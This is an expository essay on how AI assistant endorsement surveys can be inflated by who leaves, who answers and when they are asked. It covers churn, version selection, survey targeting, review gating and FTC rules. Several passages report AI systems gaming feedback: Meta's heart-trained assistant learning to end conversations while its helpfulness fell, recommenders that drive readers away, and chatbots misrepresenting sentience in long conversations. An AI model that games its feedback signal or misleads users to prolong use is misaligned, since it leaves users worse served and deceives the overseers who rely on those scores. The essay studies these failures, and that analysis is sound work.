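The cohort example assumes that discontented users leave four times as fast as contented ones. A survey of Chinese schoolteachers supports the direction of that assumption, though not its size. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers who were less satisfied with generative AI, or more anxious about it, had a stronger intention to stop using it. Teachers who intend to stop may not do so, however, and Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between programmers' negative messages and their later absence.

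Even in the cohort example, 159 of the 454 people who left within six months were content. Real users have many reasons to leave a product they are glad to have used.

Some users leave because they no longer need the assistant. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman had turned to a companion after breaking up with a human partner. About two months later, she was spending more time with friends, no longer needed the distraction and deleted the app. A man who had relied on his companion during exams drifted away once the exams were over, but he told the researchers, "Part of me wishes that it had never happened at all." She may well endorse her use, while he at least partly regrets his, even though both left because the need had passed. Knowing why someone left is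 therefore not enough to tell how they would answer an endorsement survey.

Others move to a competitor. According to Lisa, Egan's team found that consumers increasingly see ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes, and that switching jumps around major model releases. Someone who switches when a better model comes out can still be glad they used the old one.

People may also leave because they object to something the company has done. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by more than 295% in March 2026, amid objections to a deal with the US government. Some of the people who uninstalled it had presumably found its answers useful. Their endorsement of their past use might depend on whether the question made them think of the answers or the company.

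Some users leave because the company cuts them off. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. The developer of Soulmate, a companion app, shut it down. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research with 58 Soulmate users, which found that people could experience the shutdown as the loss of a relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions in five Reddit communities. When a company cuts off users who were strongly attached to its product, a survey of those who remain may understate how many of the people who started using it would endorse their use.

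### Unwilling stayers

Seven of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had broken up with an AI companion, and five of them later went back. One man stopped because he was ashamed, then returned because he was lonely. He hid it from friends who opposed AI, and said, "I just cannot stop using it." A woman who still talked to her companion was trying to break away. A company would count both as retained users. They might also endorse their use, since most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall.

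Teenagers described the same struggle in posts to Character.AI's Reddit forum. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 posts by users who appeared to be between 13 and 17. In 40 posts (12.6%), the writer had realized the habit was harming them, and in 36 (11%), the writer asked how to quit. Another 18 (5.7%) described using the service less after making friends, finding a partner or turning to other priorities, and 17 (5.4%) described stopping because new filters had made the chats dull. One teenager had deleted the app "countless times" and reinstalled it whenever they felt low.

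These percentages don't show how common each experience is among teenagers. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", which would find troubled users far more often than casual ones. A teenager who lost interest in the app had little reason to post about it.

Users who stay unwillingly make retention a weaker measure of approval, but they can make a survey of current users more accurate, because they are still there to report any regret about their use. Suppose dependence kept the discontented users in the cohort example from leaving, so that 95% of them stayed each month, the same rate as the contented users. After six months, the share of contented users would still be 60%, the true figure. The survey score would be lower and more accurate than if the discontented users could easily leave, though the product would be worse for those 400 people.

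People may also keep using an AI assistant without noticing its downsides. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who gave it up for 14 days became less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Someone might accept a little more loneliness in exchange for help at work, but their use could have this drawback even if they were happy with ChatGPT's answers.

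### Asking people who have quit

Much of the evidence about former users comes from people who were easy for researchers to find. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord communities about companion apps, and contacted people who had spoken publicly about their relationships. Someone who tried a companion app for a weekend and forgot about it would probably not have taken part.

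National surveys can reach people who have stopped using an assistant, but researchers can identify them only if the survey includes a question about past use. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in February 2026, 67% of those who didn't use chatbots said they were unlikely to do so in the next 12 months, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. This group can include both former users and people who never tried a chatbot, but only the former users belong to a starting cohort. In a survey reported in TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, 30% of respondents did not use AI chatbots, more than the year before. The increase doesn't show how many people had quit, because new users may have replaced some of those who left.

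Verasight's question about companion apps comes closer, because it identifies the 10% of adults who had used one only once. Asking them whether they were glad they had tried it would give something like an endorsement rate for this group.

A company could do this for its own product. Xiu and colleagues recommend drawing survey samples from as full a list of users as possible, instead of from those active in a fixed period. For most assistants, the natural list is the record of sign-ups, minus any accounts the company has erased. But that list misses people who use an assistant without signing up, which ChatGPT has allowed since April 2024.

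## How optimizing the survey score can change who is in the sample

In the examples so far, the assistant stayed the same while people dropped out of the sample. But companies change their assistants often and can use an endorsement survey to choose between versions. They may then end up choosing versions that drive unhappy users away or make them less likely to answer.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

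1. The score is an average over the people who answer. Nobody else affects it.
2. Changing a product changes who stays and who answers, as well as how people feel about using it.
3. A company that picks the version with the highest score will favour anything that raises the average, whatever the cause.

It follows that a version can win because its critics are missing.

A company can change who is in the sample without intending to. Suppose it tests five versions of an assistant, and 60% of the people who start using each one would endorse their use. The versions differ only in how likely endorsers are to be included in the sample relative to other people, with ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The scores then range from 55% to 64%, and the company releases the version with the highest score, which has a ratio of 1.2. If later rounds of changes have the same spread of effects, and the effects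 multiply, the ratio after five rounds is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The score is then 79%, while the true endorsement rate is still 60%. The developers may have had a good reason for every change. Changes that reduced the ratio were just as common, but the company discarded them because they lowered the score.

### Splitting a change in the score

The covariance formula for nonresponse compares respondents with everyone invited. A similar formula compares two versions of a product.

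Suppose a company replaces version A with version B. For each person, let y_A be 1 if they would endorse their use of version A and 0 otherwise, and define y_B the same way for version B. Let w be the person's probability of appearing in the survey results under B divided by that probability under A. For example, someone with a w of 0.25 is a quarter as likely to appear under B as under A.

The score for A is the mean of y_A over A's respondents. To get the score for B, we can take the same respondents, replace their old opinions with their new ones and count each person w times. In a large survey,

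score for B ≈ mean(w × y_B) / mean(w)

The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

change in score ≈ [mean(y_B) − mean(y_A)] + Cov(w, y_B) / mean(w)

The part in square brackets is the change in opinion among A's respondents. The rest comes from changes in who answers, and it is positive if people who endorse B have kept more of their chance of being in the results than people who don't. (The formula leaves out anyone who had no chance of being included under A.)

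Biologists use nearly the same formula, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait, such as height, into a part due to taller or shorter individuals having more offspring and a part due to offspring differing from their parents. In a survey, w replaces the number of offspring. The Price equation usually pairs w with the old value of the trait and adjusts the other term to match, but the total is the same.

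Suppose 10,000 people start using each version. Under version A, 6,000 would endorse their use, and everyone has a 4% chance of being in the sample. Version B is worse, and only 5,000 would endorse their use. Those 5,000 still have a 4% chance of being in the sample, but the other 5,000 have a 1% chance.

| | Would endorse | Would not endorse | Endorsements received | Other answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
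| Version A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Version B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 50 | 80% |

The change in opinion is −10 points. The value of w is 1 for people who would endorse B and 0.25 for the others, so its mean is 0.625. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.1875, and dividing it by the mean gives 0.30, or 30 points. The score therefore rises by −10 + 30 = 20 points, even though the assistant has become worse.

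The company sees only the 20-point rise. To separate the rise into its two parts, it would have to know what the people who didn't answer think.

### Models of systems that lose the people they serve badly

Researchers in machine learning have studied similar feedback loops, mostly with theory and simulation. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, asked what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its remaining users. The users belong to several groups, such as people with different accents who use a speech recognizer. The more errors a group suffers, the smaller the share of it that stays for the next round:

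users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The company then retrains the model to minimize the average error over its current users. A group that has shrunk counts for less in that average, so the new model may serve it worse, and more of its members leave.

In the paper's simplest example, the model must give everyone the same number. Half the users want −1 and half want +1, and the error is the squared distance from what they want. An answer of 0 treats both groups alike, but this balance is unstable under the paper's chosen retention rule. If a few more people who want +1 happen to leave, the answer with the lowest average error moves towards −1, which causes more of the people who want +1 to leave. In a simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance differences eventually shifted the model towards one group. After 500 rounds, almost none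 of the data came from the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues also had about 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, each copy out ten tweets using an autocomplete system. Some got tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. Compared with ordinary training, a method that gave extra weight to large errors raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who stayed from 70% to 85%. But the workers only said what they would do, and none of them actually left a product. Running the whole process with real users would have been too expensive.

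A similar loop can arise when companies compete. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, model users who sometimes go to a provider out of habit and otherwise pick whichever provider serves them best. Providers learn only from the people who choose them. The researchers prove that if habit decides at least half the time, a provider can end up with no errors on its own users and arbitrarily large errors on the whole population, even when some model would serve everyone well. Such a provider would find almost no problems if it surveyed its users.

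Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined which kinds of training lead a system to exploit changes in its user base. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A learner trained only to predict the current click has no incentive to drive readers away, but the researchers suspected that the incentive would reappear if another process selected among learners based on their results.

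The researchers first tested this in a simple game. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. Agents trained to maximize only the current round's reward mostly did not cooperate, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large enough populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one was still learning only from its immediate reward.

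The researchers then simulated a news site. Readers of each type became more or less likely to visit depending on how much they liked the top article, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. When 20 recommenders competed on accuracy, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those that competed had changed their readership more than ordinarily trained ones with the same accuracy.

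Because the researchers built the simulation so that readers would leave, it can't show how often this happens on real sites. It does show that choosing among systems by their results can favour ones that change the audience, though none was trained to do so. A company that compares versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best results makes the same kind of choice, even if each version's training ignores what users do next month.

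### Do product changes remove critics?

There is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects whether people keep talking to it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the logs of 15 models to compare nearly identical requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, partly by chance. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal clearly lowered the chance that the user would send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Unrecorded differences between the requests could bias these estimates, and someone who abandons a conversation may return the next day.

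*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users were also less likely to send another message after a slow reply. In its main estimates, each unit on its scale of slowness lowered the chance by one to two percentage points, from a base of 39%. If a company shows its survey question after the third message, a slower or more cautious version of the assistant will therefore change who sees the question.

But losing people from the sample raises the score only if they are less likely to endorse the product than those who remain, and the evidence for this is weaker. Someone who gives up after a refusal may still think well of the assistant. Among Google's programmers, Nam and colleagues found only a slight link between negative messages and later absence.

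*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI chat assistants, offers some evidence against a strong link between satisfaction and finishing the survey. It compared 129 people who finished the questionnaire with 108 who completed only part of it. Of those who finished, 81% used AI assistants daily, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Yet their average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83, compared with 3.50 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20 of those who didn't finish had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a survey can badly overrepresent heavy users without overstating satisfaction by nearly as much.

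### Retention as a counterweight

Companies also want to keep their users, so they have a reason to reject version B if it drives people away. A company that tracked active users as well as the score would see the user base shrink as the score rose.

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, gives a theoretical argument that this counterweight can work. In Ma's model, new people join a recommendation service in each period, and each existing user leaves with probability

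(1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations the person receives, from 0 to 1, and e is a personal tendency to stay, which the company can't see. Eventually departures balance arrivals and the user base settles down. Ma proves that, once it has, a new algorithm has raised the average quality that users receive if and only if it has raised the number of users. In fact, the assumptions imply that

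average quality = 1 − C / N

where N is the number of users and C depends only on who joins. A service in this model can't raise its long-run average by losing people.

The result assumes that quality affects departures in the same way under both algorithms. If a company makes it easier to cancel a subscription but leaves its recommendations unchanged, unhappy customers who had been putting off cancelling will leave. The number of users falls and the average satisfaction of those who remain rises. (Easier cancellation is probably good for customers, so a score that rises because critics have left doesn't always mean that the product is worse.) Ma's average also covers every current user, whereas a survey covers only those who answer.

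Rewarding developers for retaining users as well as for the survey score discourages them from driving critics away, because each critic who leaves lowers the user count. It doesn't discourage them from making critics less likely to answer the survey, because a critic who keeps using the assistant but doesn't respond lowers neither figure.

Rewarding retention can also keep people using an assistant when they wish they could stop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. The study can't show that these messages caused people to continue,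 since people who were already attached may have had longer conversations anyway. But a company that trained an assistant to prolong conversations might reinforce both kinds of message, and the extra use would be poor evidence that people endorsed the assistant.

### A survey question chosen because it predicts return

Some companies may choose the survey question itself for its link to retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Meta asked viewers of a social media platform's video feed how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Separate samples answered other questions, including "Was this video worth your time?" The surveys ran in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and the question about returning received 63,708 answers.

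The researchers' existing model used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would watch videos the next day, and it was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78%.

Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict how viewers would answer the question about returning, and used it to move some videos up the feed and others down. In a 14-day experiment, the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content and "not interested" responses fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Complaints could have fallen because the people who complain had left, but the small rise in sessions suggests otherwise. They caution that neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week experiment can establish longer-term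 value to users.

An assistant's developer could ask a similar question, but the answers would not measure endorsement, because someone who can't stop using a companion app could truthfully answer "very likely". The question about time well spent comes closer to measuring endorsement, but a company that kept only the questions that predict return would have dropped it.

The same result also weakens the case that critics leave. If people who felt a video had wasted their time were much less likely to come back, the answer should have improved the predictions. It didn't, but the result covers only one day and one video among many. A bad experience with an assistant may matter more, especially if it is repeated.

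### Short tests and short training horizons

Many companies judge new versions within days, but critics may take months to leave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight versions and compared each with a baseline in a seven-day experiment. Seven of the eight increased engagement, and a measure of engagement depth rose by as much as 19.4%. Meta selected training examples partly by whether a user was likely to continue the conversation within ten minutes.

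These experiments judged engagement rather than endorsement, so a version that drove many people away within a week would probably have done badly. But a seven-day test can't detect people who leave in the second month. If critics leave after the test ends, their absence can't help a version win, so the company isn't selecting for it, but the company also misses a loss of users that might have led it to reject the version. Critics may still leave, and later scores may still rise, without the company intending it.

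Ma's model includes a case where a short test misleads in this way. Three-quarters of users receive recommendations of quality 0.75, and the rest receive recommendations of quality 0.25. A new algorithm lowers quality for the first group to 0.70 and raises it for the second to 0.44. In a test lasting one period, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Once the user base has settled, however, average quality is 0.611 and there are about 3.5% fewer users than before. In Ma's simulation, the number of users stays above its original level until the seventh period.

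The delay arises because well-served users tend to stay a long time. A small increase in their rate of leaving has little effect at first but adds up over many periods, while the benefit to poorly served users appears quickly. This is a constructed example, and Ma doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

A short test on current users also covers only people who stayed with the old version. If the new version fixes the problem that made others leave, its endorsement score won't include their opinion of the fix.

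### Rewards per response, per active user and per starter

Whether losing critics raises the endorsement score depends on what the company divides endorsements by. The score is ordinarily the number of endorsements divided by the number of responses, but the company could instead divide by the number of active users or the size of the starting cohort.

In the earlier example, endorsers of version B had a 4% chance of being included and non-endorsers had a 1% chance. This could have happened in two ways. Suppose that under version A, 40% of all starters are still active when the survey runs, the company invites all of them and 10% answer. Under version B, non-endorsers might leave more often, so that only 10% of them are still active and 10% of those answer. Or they might stay but answer less often, so that 40% are still active but only 2.5% of those answer.

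| | Version A | Version B, if critics leave | Version B, if critics fall silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Active users | 4,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Responses | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Endorsements | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Endorsements per response | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Endorsements per active user | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Endorsements per starter | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Endorsements per response favor version B whether critics stop answering the survey or stop using the assistant. Endorsements per active user correctly rank version A first if critics only stop answering, but not if they stop using the assistant. Only endorsements per user who started rank version A first in both cases, because the denominator still includes those critics.

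None of these figures estimates the true endorsement rate. The figure per starter counts silence as a bad result, as does the eBay measure that divides positive ratings by all transactions, so it scores an assistant lower when satisfied users finish their task and leave. It also takes longer to produce, since the company has to wait for a cohort to use the product. And a company can raise it by getting more endorsers to answer, for example by controlling who receives an invitation. If the response rate among version B's remaining endorsers doubled to 20%, the company would receive 400 endorsements, or 4% of starters, and version B would again have the higher score.

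Counting per starter also does not account for people who never start. If a company changes its advertising so that only enthusiasts sign up, all three figures may rise. In that case the true endorsement rate has also risen, even though the assistant has not improved.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

No published study seems to have tested whether a deployed assistant raised its endorsement score by losing critics. The closest evidence comes from Meta's training of its assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emojis that users attach to its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much they used the assistant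 on the first day.

Users put hearts on about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the assistant. They randomly assigned users to the original version, one trained with a small weight on predicted hearts, or one trained with a larger weight. Hearts per prompt rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one.

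The new versions were more cheerful and more likely to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues explain that people often use a heart to close a conversation, so the assistant learned to end them. Its helpfulness score, as estimated by another model, fell by 16%.

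This is clear evidence that training on voluntary feedback can raise the rate of positive feedback without a matching improvement in the assistant. It doesn't show that critics disappeared, because Han and colleagues did not test whether different people were giving hearts, and a more cheerful tone could have drawn more hearts from the same people.

Changes in how many prompts were sent, and by whom, could also have contributed to the rise in hearts per prompt. If a user sends ten prompts and gives one heart, the rate is 10%. If the assistant ends the conversation after eight prompts and the user still gives one heart, the rate is 12.5%. The rate would also rise if people who liked the new tone sent more prompts and people who disliked it sent fewer. The largest increases were in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may have stronger feelings about tone.

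Meta could check these explanations with data from the same experiment. For each version, it would need to count the people assigned, the people still sending prompts at the end, the prompts each person sent and the people who gave at least one heart. If the number of people giving hearts had risen by 28% while the number of active users held steady, a loss of critics could not explain the result.

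## Choosing whom and when to ask, and asking too often

A company can also change its endorsement score without changing the assistant, by choosing which users see the survey and when. Response-propensity targeting means choosing whom or when to survey based on how likely people are to answer, or to answer favourably. A statistics office might use these predictions to send its best interviewers to the people least likely to answer. An app developer might use them to find people likely to give five stars.

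### Targeting to balance the sample

Survey statisticians call the statistics office's approach adaptive survey design. If 30% of young people in cities are answering and 70% of retired couples are, the office spends its remaining money on young people in cities, so that the respondents come to resemble the full sample.

To know whether this is working, the office needs a measure of balance. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed one called the R-indicator. The office estimates each person's chance of answering from recorded traits such as age and region, then takes the standard deviation of those chances, S:

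R = 1 − 2S

If everyone is equally likely to answer, S is 0 and R is 1. If half the people always answer and the other half never do, S is 0.5, which is about as high as it can go, and R is 0.

R also limits how large the nonresponse bias can be. The covariance in the earlier formula for that bias can't exceed S multiplied by the standard deviation of people's opinions. For a yes-or-no opinion that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so

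size of bias ≤ (1 − R) / (4 × response rate)

This limit holds only if the estimated chances capture every difference in people's willingness to answer. Recorded traits rarely do that.

Schouten and colleagues showed that extra effort to reach people can make a sample less balanced. In a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions, 47.2% of people had responded after one month and 59.7% after two. Official registers showed that 12.1% of the whole sample received a social allowance, but the figure among respondents was 10.5% after one month and 10.4% after two. The share of respondents with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, against a true figure of 15.0%. R fell as interviewers made more contact attempts.

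The kind of effort also affects how balanced the response is. In 2005 the office went back to two samples of 775 households that had not taken part in its Labour Force Survey. When selected interviewers with extra training visited in person, the combined response became more balanced. When the office instead offered a one-to-three-minute questionnaire by web, paper or phone, it mostly gained people similar to those who had already responded, and the balance got worse. *Representativeness indicators for measuring and enhancing the composition of survey response* (Schouten and Bethlehem, 2009) considers how to allocate fieldwork effort efficiently.

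R is less useful for surveys inside software products, where few people answer. In the earlier example, where 3% of endorsers and 1% of other users answered, the bias was 22 points, yet R would be 0.98. The bias was the same when the rates were 90% and 30%, but R would be 0.41. When response rates are low, people's chances of answering can't differ by much, so R is close to 1 however large the bias is. The company couldn't calculate even these figures, because it doesn't know who endorses the assistant. It would have to estimate R from traits such as country and subscription plan, and if those had nothing to do with endorsement, R would be close to 1.

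### Targeting to raise the score

Score-seeking targeting uses the same kind of prediction to find people who will answer favorably. In its official documentation, *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, Apple tells phone-app developers to request a rating "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after completing a task or a level of a game. This is partly a courtesy, since Apple also tells developers not to interrupt people. But a developer who follows the advice will hear less from people who never complete the task.

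The maker of an AI assistant could show its survey after a user says thank you or copies a block of code. Skipping sessions that contained an error, a refusal or a string of corrections would have much the same effect. Companies already have the tools to do this, since they could choose who sees a survey with the same language-model labels that Google and OpenAI researchers used to study users' moods and reactions.

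A company can also set a minimum tenure, surveying only people who have used the product for some time. There are fair reasons for this. Google advises Android developers to wait until a user has seen enough of an app to give useful feedback, and Anthropic limited its interview to people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. But waiting also gives unhappy users time to leave. In the earlier cohort, such departures raised the share of contented users from 60% to 72% in three months.

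Companies can also screen out unhappy users before requesting a rating. An app asks "Are you enjoying this?" and shows the rating request only to people who tap yes, while the rest see a support form. Marketers call this review gating. The software company Pendo describes a slower version in a help page for its clients, *Launch an app store rating request for iOS and Android*. Pendo suggests polling users first, then gathering "all of your happy users in a segment" and asking them for an app-store rating.

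Surveying people after a particular action isn't necessarily an attempt to raise the score. LinkedIn surveyed members soon after they had used a feature, such as people search, to learn what they thought of it. This timing would bias the score only if the company left out people whose searches had failed.

### Prompting only after successful sessions

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 600 of whom would endorse their use. Each has ten sessions a month. Sessions succeed 90% of the time for endorsers and 40% of the time for everyone else, and everyone who sees the survey answers it truthfully. (These numbers are invented.)

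| When the survey appears | Answers from endorsers | Answers from others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5% of all sessions | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| After 5% of successful sessions | 270 | 80 | 77% |
| After each user's first success in ten sessions | 600 | 398 | 60% |
| After each user's first success in two sessions | 594 | 256 | 70% |

Prompting after 5% of successful sessions raises the score by 17 points. Endorsers have 5,400 successful sessions a month and other users have 1,600, so endorsers see more than three-quarters of the prompts but make up three-fifths of users.

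Asking each person once, after their first success, almost removes the distortion in this example, because even users who are usually disappointed will nearly always have at least one good session in ten. But if people give up after two sessions, 36% of the usually disappointed users never have a success and so never see the survey. The rule therefore distorts results most for people who try the assistant only briefly, whom surveys already tend to miss.

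Timing can change people's answers as well as who responds. If a quarter of the non-endorsers felt generous after a good session and said they endorsed their use, the score in the second row would rise from 77% to 83%.

### Prompts timed by a learning system

A company might let software learn when to show the survey. The software would try different moments, record which ones got answers and choose those more often. It could do this without any instructions about user satisfaction.

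Suppose the software begins by showing 10,000 survey prompts to users who have just thanked the assistant and 10,000 to users who have just corrected it. After thanks, 4% of people answer, and 90% of those endorse the assistant. After a correction, 1% answer, and 40% of those endorse it. The company receives 500 answers, and its score is 80%. The software then shows all 20,000 prompts after thanks. The company now receives 800 answers, and its score is 90%. The response rate has also risen, from 2.5% to 4%, so both figures on the manager's screen look better.

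This happens because, in the example, contented people are more willing to answer. If annoyed users answered more, software rewarded for the number of answers would target them, and the score would fall. Software rewarded for the score itself would survey people at happy moments either way, and a company that kept whichever timing rule scored highest would end up doing the same. When the timing changes along with the assistant, the effect of timing is included in the part of the score change that comes from who answers.

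The company can protect its score by setting aside a small random sample of users, surveying them at times that the software doesn't control, and calculating the score from their answers alone. It could still use the other prompts to collect comments or bug reports.

### Review gating and the rules against it

Companies have also tampered with feedback after receiving it. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, announced its first case over a company's efforts to conceal negative reviews. According to the FTC (2022), the clothing retailer Fashion Nova used software that posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower ones for approval. The agency alleged that the company approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews held from late 2015 until November 2019. Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million and to post all reviews of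 products it was selling, except those that were obscene, unlawful or unrelated to the product or service. In MediaPost's *Fashion Nova To Pay $4.2 Million For Allegedly Suppressing Bad Reviews*, a spokesperson called the allegations "inaccurate and deceptive" and said that the company had "never suppressed" reviews.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect that October and covers some forms of review suppression. A business that has hidden reviews for being negative may not suggest that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received. It may withhold reviews for reasons such as obscene language, if it applies the same criteria to good and bad reviews. It also may not offer rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template dated December 22, cites penalties of up to $53,088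 per violation.

In answers to common questions, FTC staff write that the rule does not specifically ban requesting reviews only from customers who seem happy, but that doing so could violate the FTC Act, an older and broader law. Under the agency's endorsement guides, which LexBlog quotes, advertisers also should not distort what consumers think of a product when "procuring" reviews.

None of this directly governs a private endorsement survey. The 2024 rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site or platform that displays such evaluations. A company that surveyed only its happiest users and advertised the result might still be deceiving customers, but if it used the result only to choose between versions of its assistant, no advertisement would mislead anyone. Frik and colleagues found no official standards for designing feedback tools in generative AI products.

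Google tells Android developers not to ask users any question, such as "Do you like the app?", before or while showing the app-rating card. Apple requires developers to use its standard rating prompt instead of custom ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines* (2020). These rules make it harder to screen users with a question before asking for a rating, but they leave the timing to the developer. It is less clear whether Google's rule covers a poll that a user answered a week earlier, as in Pendo's method.

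Both stores also limit how often a user sees the prompt. Apple's devices show it at most three times in 365 days. Google doesn't publish an exact limit, but says a second request within a month may not produce a prompt, so it advises developers to "target the best possible moment". Google doesn't say this is when users are happiest, but a developer with only three chances a year has more reason to save them for when a user seems pleased.

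### Surveys that change what customers do

Targeting can also mislead a company about the effects of the survey itself. Psychologists have found that asking people about a product can change what they do next, which they call the mere measurement effect. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2007) studied this effect in *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings*, using data from 29 customer surveys over four years at a company that sold goods through catalogues and a website.

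Comparing the purchases of customers who answered a survey with those of customers who didn't is a misleading way to measure the survey's effect, for two reasons. The company may have chosen to survey people who were likely to buy anyway, which Anderson and colleagues call targeting bias. The people who agree to answer may also be keener customers than those who refuse, which they call response bias. In their invented example, a company with 10,000 customers decides to survey only the 1,000 with the highest incomes. It calls 200 of them, and 50 answer. If 15 of the 50 later buy something, their purchase rate is 30%, compared with 24.7% among the other 950 high earners. The survey could have caused the gap, but the people who agreed to take it could also have been more likely to buy already.

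In the real data, a model without corrections for these biases estimated that answering a survey made customers buy 15% more often. With the corrections, it estimated that answering made them buy over 17% less often. The drop was large among newer customers and small among longer-standing ones. The company hadn't assigned its surveys at random, so the corrected figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it concerns purchases rather than satisfaction. Still, correcting for targeting and willingness to answer reversed the sign of the result, which shows how far they can distort a comparison.

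Anderson and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Dholakia and Morwitz at a financial services firm, which surveyed a randomly chosen group of customers by phone about their satisfaction. Customers who answered were more likely than those who didn't to do further business with the firm if they were satisfied, and less likely if they were dissatisfied. The effects grew for several months before fading. Customers chose whether to answer, so part of the difference may have existed before the survey. If an endorsement survey has a similar effect, asking unhappy users for their opinion could make some of them leave sooner, and the next survey would miss them.

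### Survey fatigue

People who receive too many surveys may develop survey fatigue and refuse to take part, break off partway through or answer carelessly to get rid of the question. Refusing and breaking off seem to be different habits. According to *Breakoff and unit nonresponse across web surveys*, people who ignored one survey were considerably more likely to ignore later ones, but people who broke off were much less consistent from one survey to the next. People who received several invitations in a short time were also less likely to respond.

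Careless answers can change the score without lowering the response rate. If 80% of a survey's respondents would endorse the assistant, and a fifth of all respondents start tapping yes or no at random, the score falls to 74%. If that fifth always tap the button nearest their thumb instead, the score could rise or fall.

Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer (2004), in *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue*, ran two randomized experiments at a selective liberal arts college. In the first, they sent half of the 649 final-year students a seven-page questionnaire in the spring. Soon afterwards they sent the whole class another survey. The response rate to this second survey was 57% among students who had received the earlier questionnaire and 67% among those who had not.

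In the second experiment, the researchers divided 576 first-year students into four groups of 144. When they sent out a survey about campus dining in late November, 68% of students who had received no earlier survey responded, compared with 58% after one earlier survey and 46% after two. The next survey came in March:

| Earlier surveys that year | Response rate in March |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
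| One | 63% |
| Two | 47% |
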